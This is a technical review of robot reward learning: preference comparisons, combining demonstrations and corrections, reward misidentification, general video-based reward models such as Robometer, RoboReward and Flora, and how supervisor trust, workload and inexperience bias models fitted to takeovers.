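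Hejna and Sadigh pretrained on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated jobs for a robot arm. Each task had 25 variations with 6,000 comparisons each, or 1.5 million in total, so only the new task is "few-shot". A computer labelled every comparison using the benchmark's true rewards. If an engineer has policies for the old tasks but no rewards, they suggest labelling each task's own policy as better at that task than the other tasks' policies. The owner of a fleet that already does ten jobs could produce these labels without asking anyone.

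They then tested six new tasks, again with a computer judging the comparisons. The number of comparisons ranged from 200 for closing a window or a door to 2,500 for Sweep Into, the most demanding task. This was a twentieth of the number PEBBLE was originally given, but success was close to 100% on almost every task. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of comparisons.

The human trials were much smaller. One expert, who already knew the simulated tasks, answered 64 questions about closing a window and 100 about closing a door. Answering took up to an hour, while the expert trained four policies at once. PEBBLE never learned to close the window but made some progress with the door, probably because slamming the arm into a door can close it. The pretrained reward model instead encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pretraining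 that constrains the new reward too much.

Four people also taught a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a target, using 48 comparisons per policy. The pretrained method did better than PEBBLE for all four. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward, although that threshold is rough because it comes from only four people.

The results on a real arm are less impressive than the simulated ones. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies in simulation with computer-generated answers and then transferred them to the arm. In the reaching task, the arm stopped an average of about 6 centimetres from its target, compared with 10 to 13 for PEBBLE. In the pushing task, it left the block an average of 19 centimetres from one goal and 6 from another. They had defined success as within 2.5 centimetres for reaching and 5 for pushing, so none of these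 averages met the threshold.

All the new Meta-World tasks used the same simulated arm and the same kind of state as the old ones. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adapting when the new task is very different, but they did not test this.

Later work has tried to use less pretraining data. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested the 2022 method with 100 human labels on each of two or three earlier tasks and another 100 on the new one. The method did poorly in every test, which suggests that its original success depended on the 1.5 million comparisons.

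PrefO2O uses the same few hundred labels from earlier tasks and none from the new one. A network turns each segment of robot behaviour into a short list of numbers, and the difference between two lists represents a comparison. During the new task, PrefO2O pairs up segments and uses optimal transport, the matching calculation behind FLOAT, to find similar pairs from the old tasks. It then takes a vote of the labels on those old pairs to predict which new segment is better. The result counts for less if the vote is split or the new pair is unlike the old data. On simulated benchmarks, the resulting policies matched or beat ones trained on comparisons labelled automatically using the true reward. Performance dropped by only 5 to 15 percentage points when the old labels came from a different robot.

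Wang and colleagues argue that people have similar preferences across related tasks, such as for efficient movement and a stable grip. Labels borrowed from a related task can transfer these shared preferences, but learning that a supervisor wants something unusual in the new task would take at least a few new comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that needs few comparisons because it starts from a rough reward the engineer already has and learns only a correction to it.

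### Choosing which questions to ask

A robot can also learn more from each answer by choosing its questions carefully. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train three reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The computer then looks for a pair of motions on which the models make confident but conflicting predictions, because either answer will show that at least one model is wrong. It scores each pair by its *information gain*, the expected number of bits the answer will provide about which model is right. The table applies their formula to three invented questions.

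| Probability that the person picks the first motion, according to each model | Expected information |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 bits |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.65 bits |

The answer to the second question is as uncertain as possible, but asking the question is pointless because the response wouldn't be evidence for any model over the others.

Mehta and Losey tested this with 500 simulated people, who each gave one demonstration and answered ten questions. Robots that chose questions by information gain learned significantly better motions than robots that chose them at random.

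Hejna and Sadigh also picked questions on which several reward models disagreed, but found that the two segments often looked identical to people. The segments might differ only slightly in the angle of a joint. A simulated person can still tell them apart because it calculates the reward of each segment. For the human trials on Meta-World, Hejna and Sadigh therefore let people skip questions and chose half of the questions at random. Even with a simulated person answering, choosing questions by disagreement helped a lot with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks.

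### Adding demonstrations and corrections

A supervisor who has just corrected a robot has already provided information that comparisons would take a long time to collect. Mehta and Losey turn all three kinds of feedback into comparisons, so that one small reward model can learn from them together. For a demonstration, the computer makes many smoothly distorted copies of the person's motion and trains the model to score the original above the copies. For a correction, the new motion should score above both the stretch of robot motion it replaced and distorted copies of itself. When the person ranks two robot motions, the model learns only that one is better than the other. Training minimises the sum of the three losses:

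$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{demonstrations}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{corrections}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preferences}}(\theta).$$

A program then searches for the motion with the highest total reward, so the robot doesn't have to learn by trial and error next to a person.

The distorted copies provide plenty of comparisons without extra human effort, but using them this way assumes that the person's motion is better than the copies. This is doubtful for takeovers, which often set the robot back in Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings. Mehta and Losey acknowledge that people can be consistently wrong in one kind of feedback and reliable in another. For example, someone who can't reach across a table will give demonstrations that stop short, but can still tell which of two robot motions gets to the other side.

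In the first test, 15 simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee, either close to the table or without passing over a laptop. Each gave six inputs. Giving two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons worked better than giving six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. Some of the benefit may come from timing, because each correction responds to what the robot has learned so far, whereas the demonstrations all come at the start. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone.

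Fifteen real people then taught a robot arm three tasks, with five people per task and again six inputs each. Teaching and learning took about ten minutes. On a task that required the arm to keep away from the person, the combined method did significantly better than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks, it did significantly better than the two alternatives that learned a reward from demonstrations or comparisons, but not significantly better than copying the person's actions. With so few people per task, only large differences would be statistically significant.

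Some more recent work keeps different kinds of feedback in different forms. To preserve what each kind means, *JevVLA* (2026) uses different losses for corrected actions, the outcomes of alternative attempts, and distances from demonstrations.

Mehta and Losey also examined whether it helps to give the robot a list of features that might matter, such as its height above the table. When the list included every relevant feature, an existing method that learned only how much each one counted did better than their network. But when one feature was missing, that method got worse as simulated people answered more questions, because it fit every answer using only the listed features.

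### High accuracy with the wrong reward

A network that learns directly from the state doesn't need such a list, but it can still fit people's answers using the wrong feature. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulations where they knew the true reward. For each task, they recorded 324 runs of varying quality, labelled all 52,326 possible pairs by the true reward, and trained a small network on the labelled pairs. They checked its accuracy on 1,770 pairs of new runs, then used it as the reward for training a policy. The table compares that policy with one trained on the true reward.

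| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The failures came from the learned rewards rather than from reinforcement learning. The failing policies received higher total learned rewards than the good ones.

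The feeding task shows how this can happen. Let $d$ be the distance from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward penalises $|d|$, but the network learned something closer to a penalty on $d$. The two penalties are equal when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in nearly all the recordings. With the spoon 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The accuracy test couldn't reveal the error because its recordings came from the same kinds of runs.

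In the reaching task, the misleading feature was speed. Fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Removing inputs irrelevant to the true reward helped considerably in this task but not in feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input.

Leaving out a relevant input can be just as harmful. In one version of the feeding task, a learned reward led to 97% success when the network received information about the food, and 4% when it did not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it. A reward model may therefore need inputs, such as an extra camera view, that the robot's policy does not.

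More comparisons helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140, but success at scratching stayed near zero even with 52,326. Tien and colleagues also tried repeatedly comparing the newest policy's behaviour with earlier runs and updating the reward model. This should expose errors like the one with the spoon, but performance was still poor after 50 rounds. Hejna and Sadigh also collected answers as the policy learned, and their policies usually succeeded. The two studies differ in their tasks, their pretraining and how they update the reward model, so it isn't clear which of these explains the different results.

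*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for this kind of error. It can also appear when only the scene changes. Hwang and colleagues trained reward models on simulated images of two cubes, where the arm should pick up the larger cube, which was always red. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicted the right preference for 83% of new pairs, but only 17% when the colours were swapped. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was relying mostly on colour.

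To address this, they ask for a short reason with each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the network represents behaviour. Training then requires the model to explain the choice using the part of the representation along that direction, and discourages it from using the rest. After training on four tasks in which the larger cube was sometimes red and sometimes blue, the model was 96% accurate on the colour-swapped picking task, compared with 53% for a model trained on the same tasks without reasons.

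Reasons helped less with a completely new task. After training on 2,000 comparisons from each of three related tasks, the model's accuracy on the new task was 66% with reasons and 55% without. A computer generated all the labels and reasons, and a busy supervisor's reasons would probably be less precise.

### Matching new objects by what the person wants

When a new task differs mainly in the objects involved, it may be possible to keep the old reward model and change its input. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. A reward model fitted to those demonstrations can't sensibly score modelling clay, which doesn't look like a paintbrush and has a name less similar to "paintbrush" than "toothbrush" is.

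GIFT first gives a language model descriptions of the person's demonstrations along with ordinary robot motions in the same scenes, and asks what the person was trying to achieve. The answer might be "pack art supplies". In a new scene, the language model decides whether each object is relevant to that intent. If it is, GIFT replaces the object in the state description with the training object that had the same role, so the clay becomes a paintbrush. Otherwise it marks the object as a distractor. The old reward model then scores the translated motion:

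$$\tilde R(\xi') = R\big(f(\xi')\big),$$

where $\xi'$ is the new motion, $f$ is the translation and $R$ is the original reward. Nobody has to provide new labels or retrain the reward model.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects. They used a known reward to simulate a person's preferences between pairs of motions, then measured how often the translated reward predicted those preferences. GIFT did about 7% better than the next best method at keeping a mug away from electronics and at sweeping paper away from a spill. It did 20% better at packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, where the right choice depended more on the person's purpose. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or by asking the language model without telling it the intent. The last method often missed relevant objects,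 so some of GIFT's improvement came from working out the intent first. On a real arm, GIFT also favoured packing the clay and storing a phone with the valuables.

The method depends on the language model describing the intent at the right level of generality. "Pack painting supplies", for example, would be too narrow to include the clay, and GIFT cannot abstain when its inference is uncertain. In the experiments, GIFT also received the name of every object, whereas a working robot would have to recognise the objects from its cameras.

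GIFT translates what the objects are but leaves positions and movements unchanged. It could help a reward model trained with a spoon work with a fork, but it would not stop the robot from moving the fork behind the person's head.

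## General reward models trained on many robots and tasks

An engineer can use one large reward model trained on recordings of many robots and tasks instead of fitting a small model to each task. The argument for this is that much of what makes an attempt good or bad is the same across robots and tasks. A spilled drink or a half-closed drawer looks similar whichever robot caused it, so a model trained on enough examples might score a new task correctly with few or no local labels. These models usually start from a *vision-language model*, a network already trained on huge numbers of images, videos and texts, so they can recognise a bowl and interpret an instruction before their training on robots begins.

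### How Robometer learns from pairs of videos

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents Robometer, a general reward model trained on just over a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people working by hand. Unlike MILE, which two of the same researchers (Korkmaz and Bıyık) developed, Robometer does not model a supervisor's decisions.

Robometer takes a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and eight frames from a video. For each frame, it predicts the robot's progress, between 0 and 1, and the probability that the task is complete. Each prediction depends only on the current and earlier frames, so the model can score a robot that is still working.

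Most of the recordings are successful demonstrations, which supply progress labels for free. Frame $t$ of a demonstration with $T$ frames gets the label $t/T$, so a robot halfway through the video counts as halfway through the task. This is crude even for a good demonstration, and it makes no sense for a robot that nearly finishes and then drops the bowl. Liang and colleagues therefore learn from failed attempts mainly by comparison. The model receives two videos with one instruction, and a separate output predicts which video fits the instruction better. The loss for this prediction is again the negative log-likelihood, and training minimises its sum with the losses for progress and success:

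$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}}.$$

Nobody has to watch the pairs and choose. A program makes them from existing recordings in three ways:

- Different outcomes. The program pairs two attempts at the same task and ranks a success above a failure. Some datasets include human scores for partial success, in which case the higher score wins.
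- Different tasks. The instruction belongs to only one of the two videos, and that video wins. The other gets a progress label of 0 throughout, however well the robot did its own task.
- Rewinding. The program plays part of a successful demonstration backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The original wins, and the progress labels for the reversed part go down.

### Ranking attempts by quality

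Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 976 recordings from three universities, in scenes that none of the compared models had trained on. The recordings show six kinds of body, including human hands, and three of these were also new to Robometer. The team mainly compared Robometer with two models that Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues introduced in *RoboReward* (2026).

A useful reward model should give a successful attempt a higher final score than a partly successful one, and a partly successful one a higher score than a failure. *Kendall's tau* measures how well the scores reproduce this order. If $C$ pairs of attempts are in the right order, $D$ are in the wrong order and there are $N$ pairs altogether, then

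$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{N}.$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores about 0 and a reversed one scores −1. Robometer scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger. If there are no ties, a score of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%.

The next table shows what each part of Robometer's training contributed.

| Training | Kendall's tau | Gap in final score between successes and failures | Correlation with elapsed time in successful videos |
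|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Preferences added, without failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.94 |

The model trained only on progress labels barely separated successes from failures, because its training videos always showed the robot succeeding. Adding wrong-task pairs and rewound videos raised tau by 0.23, and adding real failures raised it by another 0.10. Much of the improvement therefore came from artificial comparisons, which take almost no effort to make. Rewound videos seem to matter most, since removing them lowered the full model's score to 0.48, a bigger drop than removing either of the other kinds of pair.

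The last column hardly changes, although researchers often use this measure to evaluate reward models. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1 on it. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, also objects that tests on successful demonstrations can't distinguish progress from elapsed time.

Some of Robometer's lead over RoboReward comes from more data. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's much smaller dataset, its tau was 0.55. Examining both videos together also helped. A version that scored each video separately and compared the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula reached only 0.33.

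### Adapting the model and putting it to work

To see whether Robometer is a good starting point for a new setting, Liang and colleagues trained it further on about 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. This raised tau on the data from 0.44 to 0.80, while the original vision-language model reached only 0.10 with the same training. Training a small set of added weights worked almost as well as training the whole network and needed only one graphics processor. Robometer's earlier general training clearly helped, but 11,000 recordings are far more than a supervisor could label between other duties, so the experiment doesn't show how much a few dozen local labels would help.

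Without extra training, Robometer also supplied rewards for reinforcement learning on a real arm. The arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a table, which its pretrained policy managed in 20% of attempts. After about 40 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% of attempts with Robometer's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's. In a harder task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The reward model also detected success, so people only had to reset the scene.

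Each of these figures comes from 20 test attempts. The difference on the bowl task, 17 successes compared with 11, could be partly luck, but 14 compared with 4 is hard to explain by luck. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Robometer's wrong-task pairs are designed to prevent this error.

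Stalls, oscillations or drops in the same progress predictions can also signal that a robot is failing. Liang and colleagues tested this on 100 recordings of seven tasks, including 70 failures. About half the failures were irreversible, such as spills, and in the rest the robot stalled or stopped too soon. Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Robometer's scores ranged from 0.58 for folding a towel to 0.94 for moving a banana, so an engineer would still need to check it on each new task.

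### RoboReward and the mistakes of general-purpose models

Whereas Robometer scores every frame, RoboReward gives a whole attempt a single score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Lee and colleagues also had too few recorded failures, so they made failed examples, mainly by changing the instruction instead of the video. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a 5 if that was the instruction, partial credit if the instruction was "place pepper in the shelf", and no credit if it was "clean the pot on the stove". Language models wrote these instructions and rejected any that didn't fit the video. Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos so that they ended before the task was done. Without these altered examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 points to 1.45.

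They then compared 22 models on 2,831 attempts by 14 kinds of robot, after people had checked every score. The larger RoboReward model had the smallest average error, at 0.67 points, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically to reason about robots, came eleventh with 0.91.

No model was reliable on every robot and task. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.10 points on one set of pick-and-place recordings, but by 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling a towel. An engineer with a new robot can't know in advance how accurate the model will be.

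Lee and colleagues also examined errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. It gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. It also gave full marks when a toy monkey that belonged on a towel was apparently still hanging above it. When the researchers asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it described a firm grasp and a pull that the video didn't clearly show. It had identified the objects correctly, then filled in what usually happens.

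The researchers measured the effect of such errors by training a real robot arm through reinforcement learning with rewards from different sources. In one condition, a person marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

| Source of reward | Moving the toy monkey | Opening the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
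| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward came much closer to the person than Gemini did, although it hadn't trained on either task. Reward models with smaller errors also produced better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83.

### Results from late 2026

*FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, October 2026) presents an open 27-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA. It compares the model with current general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on the recordings from both benchmarks.

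| Model | Kendall's tau on Robometer's benchmark | Average error on RoboReward's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, smaller | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| RoboReward, larger | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Robometer | 0.64 | 0.75 (trained only on RoboReward's data) |
| Flora | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The best ranking now comes from a model that was not built specifically to score robots. Similarly, *D&A* (2026) prompts an off-the-shelf model to describe a video and then, separately, to assess it. With Gemini 3 Flash, this method matched Robometer and RoboReward without any training on robot data.

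But ranking finished attempts is easier than finding the moment when one went wrong. Leng and colleagues had people label every half-second step of 40 recordings as normal, suboptimal or a failure. Flora identified 53% of the failure steps, while GPT-6 Astra identified none and every other general-purpose model identified less than 12%. Flora also labelled about 11% of the normal steps as failures. It uses later frames to judge each step, which suits it to labelling old recordings but not to warning a supervisor in time.

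In *Yuheng*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested several models in November on 1,101 recordings of 90 unfamiliar tasks. About 60% of the attempts did not succeed, a much larger share than in most robot datasets. The researchers checked whether each model could tell which of two moments in a recording was further along, or that the two were about equal. Robometer was right 80% of the time in successful attempts but only 63% in the others, and Flora's accuracy fell by a similar amount. In one recording, a robot lifted a fork and dropped it outside its box, which undid all its progress, yet Robometer's estimate of progress still reached 71%.

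Yuheng, their own model, receives some local information in the form of a few frames from one successful demonstration. The user gives each frame $i$ a progress value $p_i$. The model estimates how closely the current image matches each frame, as probabilities $\pi_i$, and averages the values:

$$\hat p = \sum_i \pi_i\, p_i.$$

Suppose three frames have values of 0%, 20% and 100%, and the probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The estimate is 26%. If the user changes the middle value to 60%, the same probabilities give 58%. When Liu and colleagues made this change for a robot closing a drawer, the estimate for the middle of the task rose from 20.3% to 59.9% without retraining.

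Yuheng's estimates were off by an average of 9.8 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for GPT-6 Astra, 19.1 for Flora and 22.9 for Robometer. The comparison is uneven because Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra received the reference demonstration, while Flora and Robometer can't use one. Yuheng had also trained on labels from the same annotation process as the benchmark's, although people checked the benchmark's labels.

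A more informative comparison is between two versions of Yuheng that both received the reference frames. The first trained on labels based on elapsed time in successful attempts, much like Robometer's progress labels. The second trained on labels that followed what had physically happened, including in failures. The average error was 24.6 points for the first and 9.8 for the second. One demonstration of a new task is therefore not enough by itself. Yuheng also needed only about 16,000 training recordings, a 65th of Robometer's total, so careful labels can make up for having much less data.

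The reference demonstration doesn't have to come from the same robot. Liu and colleagues took four frames from a video of a person putting a cucumber in a crate and used them to score a five-fingered robot hand. Estimated progress rose to 90% when the hand succeeded and fell from 42% to 1% when it dropped the cucumber. These are single examples, but they show a kind of transfer between bodies that isn't possible with a small model fitted to one robot's joint positions.

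Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, limit the damage from bad progress estimates by using the estimates only briefly. Their simulated robots moved through homes looking for objects, and an off-the-shelf model estimated progress from the camera images. A robot earned reward only when its estimated progress reached a new high. If the estimates ran 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, the false 0.9 would leave the robot almost no reward to earn for the rest of the task, so the researchers discarded estimates that were far above their neighbours. To give the value function a reasonable start, they used the remaining estimates for the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, then relied on task success and a measure of the policy's confidence. The progress estimates mainly helped the robots finish faster, while the confidence measure did more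 to raise success rates.

### Task progress and the supervisor's judgement

These models learn from comparisons based on outcomes and instructions. *Dream2Reward* (2026) likewise describes recent general reward models as learning mainly progress, preferences or success, often using failures or artificial negative examples. Robometer's program has no basis for ranking one fully successful attempt above another at the same task, even if the arm nearly hit a glass in one of them. RoboReward's scoring guide covers only the final state, not how long the robot took. A supervisor who values speed and one who values caution would therefore get the same scores, although they would probably take over from the robot at different moments.

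There is direct evidence that a general model can partly replace a person in judging an attempt once it ends. When Lee and colleagues used RoboReward's scores instead of a person's success labels, the resulting policies were 10 percentage points worse on one task and 25 on the other. But people rarely disagree about whether a drawer is open, so personal standards could make little difference in this experiment.

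The evidence about takeovers is less direct. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow a loss of progress, so a model that tracks progress should predict some of them. However, their rule used a value function trained for each task, and it reacts to a fall of about 0.16 within nine steps. In Liu and colleagues' test, the average error was 0.23 for Robometer and 0.10 for Yuheng. These errors aren't directly comparable with that fall, because value and progress are different scales and an error that affects the start and end of the fall equally cancels out. Even so, a general model would need to be quite precise to detect changes of this size.

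The test of Robometer's alarms, like the tests of FLOAT, measured how well they detected failures, not takeovers. The half-second labels in Leng and colleagues' study are closer to a supervisor's judgements, since the annotators also marked actions that were hesitant or imprecise but recoverable. But the annotators worked from recordings and shared guidelines, and never had to decide whether an interruption was worth the effort.

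A more direct test would run a general reward model on a log of takeovers by several supervisors and check whether its scores fell before each takeover. Researchers could then add a small model fitted to a few of each supervisor's takeovers. If this greatly improved the predictions, the general score would be missing something specific to individual supervisors.

People can teach a general model some of their standards without taking over from the robot. Flora accepts a *rubric*, a list of steps with the points that each can earn, so a user can decide how much a tidy finish is worth. On 40 recordings that people had graded with such rubrics, Flora's error was 6.5 on a scale where a perfect attempt earns 100, and GPT-6 Astra's was 3.6. Yuheng's adjustable progress values serve a similar purpose. Robometer's estimates also depend on how the instruction is worded. In a coffee-making task, its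 progress estimate stagnated with a brief instruction but rose steadily with one that described the steps.

These methods require the supervisor to state a standard in words or numbers in advance. The model may also be unable to detect some of the supervisor's reasons for taking over. Robometer can't sense contact forces or a weakening grip until the effects appear on camera, and it isn't trained to recognise dangerous states. Liang and colleagues suggest adding a safety output trained on safety labels. Takeovers could supply some of those labels if the engineer can tell which ones were made for safety reasons.

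## What goes wrong when the supervisor changes

Most models fitted to takeovers assume that the supervisor is *stationary*, meaning that they judge the robot in the same way throughout the time the engineer collects the data and uses the model. If the supervisor changes, such a model attributes the new pattern of takeovers to a change in the robot.

MILE's probit formula makes the error easy to calculate. A supervisor takes over with probability $\Phi(g - c)$, where $g$ is how much better their own action is than the one they expect from the robot, and $c$ is the cost of stepping in. Suppose the true gap in some situation is 1.5 and the cost is 1. The supervisor takes over $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, of the time. Then they get a second job to do, the cost rises to 2, and takeovers fall to $\Phi(-0.5)$, or 31%. The robot behaves exactly as before. An engineer who refits the gap with the cost still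 fixed at 1 has to solve

$$\Phi(g - 1) = 0.31,$$

which gives $g = 0.5$. The model credits the robot with closing two-thirds of the gap, an improvement it did not make. Takeover rates alone can't expose the mistake, because they depend only on the difference $g - c$.

If the supervisor starts intervening less often, the harm depends on what the model is for. An alarm retrained on the new data would go off less often for the same problems. RLIF would apply fewer penalties, so the robot would learn less strongly to avoid the situation. HG-DAgger would receive fewer corrections, but each would still be as good an example, as long as the supervisor steers as well as before.

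If the cost rises equally in every situation, every inferred gap falls by the same amount, so the situations stay in the right order. The order can be wrong when the engineer combines data from before and after the change, as in this invented log.

| Situation | When it occurs | True gap | True cost | Takeovers | Gap inferred with a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping gripper | Morning | 1.5 | 1 | 69% | 1.5 |
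| Tangled cable | Afternoon | 2.0 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |

The tangled cable is the more serious problem, but the model ranks it second.

Choices between robots are less sensitive to a change of supervisor. Under Luce's rule, a penalty that applies equally to every robot cancels because it adds the same constant to all the scores. It no longer cancels if the supervisor can also choose to help nobody.

### Trust and a second task

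Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 students watch a simulated robot collect items from grocery shelves. While watching, the students had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on another screen. In each of 60 trials, the robot either asked for help or tried to collect the item by itself. If it tried by itself, the student could interrupt and steer it with a joystick. The robot's own attempts succeeded 96% of the time when its path was clear and 75% when an obstacle blocked it.

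The students' interruption rate was 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study by the same research group that had no second task. If we put these rates into the probit formula and assume the same gap in both studies, the second task raised the threshold for stepping in by about 0.37. The two studies may have differed in other ways, and Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest divided attention only as a possible explanation.

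They also fitted a formula for the probability that a student lets the robot carry on. For an item behind an obstacle, it is

$$P(\text{rely}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.20\,T + 0.40\,G - 2.7)}},$$

where $T$ is the student's trust in the robot and $G$ is their engagement in the tracking task, from 0 to 10. Students reported their trust on an 11-point scale after each trial. The table shows what the formula predicts for the same robot facing the same obstacle.

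| Trust | Engagement in the other task | Probability of interrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 13% |
| 4 | 8 | 21% |
| 7 | 5 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 48% |

When the path is clear, the probability is about 1% in all four cases. The supervisor's state of mind therefore matters most in difficult situations, where engineers most need reliable labels.

In the fitted model, 92% of trust carries over from one trial to the next, so the effect of one event takes about eight trials to halve. A failure behind an obstacle leaves trust 1.2 points lower than a success would. For the case in the first row of the table, this raises the probability of an interruption from 13% to 16%. One failure makes little difference, but several in a row would add up. A model whose only input is the current state can't represent this effect, and neither can the nine-step progress rule, because the failures may have happened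 several tasks earlier.

The formula doesn't show what causes what. The researchers measured engagement through tracking scores, and a student who distrusts the robot may track badly because they are watching it. The direction of the effect may also vary between tasks. In this study, people interrupted less when they trusted the robot more, whereas Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald report that people tended to correct a robot sooner when it seemed more competent.

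People's trust also responds differently to the same events. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, asked 51 people to supervise a simulated swarm of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the swarm out to search faster or draw it together to detect survivors more reliably. They also solved subtraction problems and reported each rise or fall in their trust. About 59% of them gained and lost trust at similar rates, 33% lost it quickly and regained it slowly, and 8% did the opposite. Two supervisors who see the same failures could therefore stay wary for different lengths of time. However, the study modelled reported trust and did not test whether that trust predicted interventions.

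A supervisor who trusts a robot may stop watching it altogether. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) models this with a supervisor who decides before each task whether to monitor the robot. One demonstration assumes that the supervisor monitors 100% of the time at the lowest of four trust levels and 24% of the time at the highest. If the supervisor stopped half of the runs they watched, they would intervene in 50% of all runs at the lowest level and 12% at the highest, even though neither the robot nor the supervisor's standards had changed. The lack of an intervention from a trusting supervisor is therefore weak evidence of approval.

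### More robots than one person can watch

A growing fleet also competes for attention. Swamy and colleagues warn that a supervisor who can't evaluate every robot may make systematically worse choices.

Suppose one robot in a fleet of twelve is in trouble and has a score of 3, while the others have scores of 0. If the supervisor can see all twelve, Luce's rule gives a 65% chance that they help the robot in trouble. Now suppose the supervisor has time to look at only four, picked at random. The robot in trouble has a one-in-three chance of being among those four, and if it is, the supervisor has an 87% chance of choosing it, so it gets help 29% of the time. Fitting a model as if the supervisor had seen all twelve would require lowering the robot's score from 3 to 1.5 to match that 29%.

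A supervisor's consistent habits do more damage than random oversights, which only make the scores too similar. If the supervisor always checks the top row of the screen first, the model may learn that whatever those robots usually do needs help. Swamy and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the scores to choices from a small fleet, which works if the supervisor can watch that many robots and would want the same things in a larger fleet.

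### People who are still learning

A new supervisor may not yet know which problems the robots can solve on their own, or even what a good result looks like, so their early choices partly reflect inexperience.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a person who began without knowing the rewards on a grid and learned them by trial and error. The grid had 25 cells, with one hole and two goals. Each goal could be worth 0 to 4 points, which makes 25 possible reward functions, so an observer would give the true one a probability of 4% before seeing any behaviour. An observer that assumed the person already knew the grid still gave the true one a probability barely above 4% after 181 attempts.

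The earliest attempts misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording starts. An observer that allowed for learning did much better, even if some of its assumptions about how the person learned were wrong. In one test, a setting between 0 and 1 controlled how the simulated person learned from delayed rewards. When the true setting was 0.5, observers that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%.

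Beginners can even reveal more than experts. In a simple example from the same paper, two buttons each produce an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. If a beginner presses one button, gets a banana and switches to the other, that suggests they prefer apples. But the observer can infer this only if it knows which fruit the beginner received and takes into account that the beginner is still learning.

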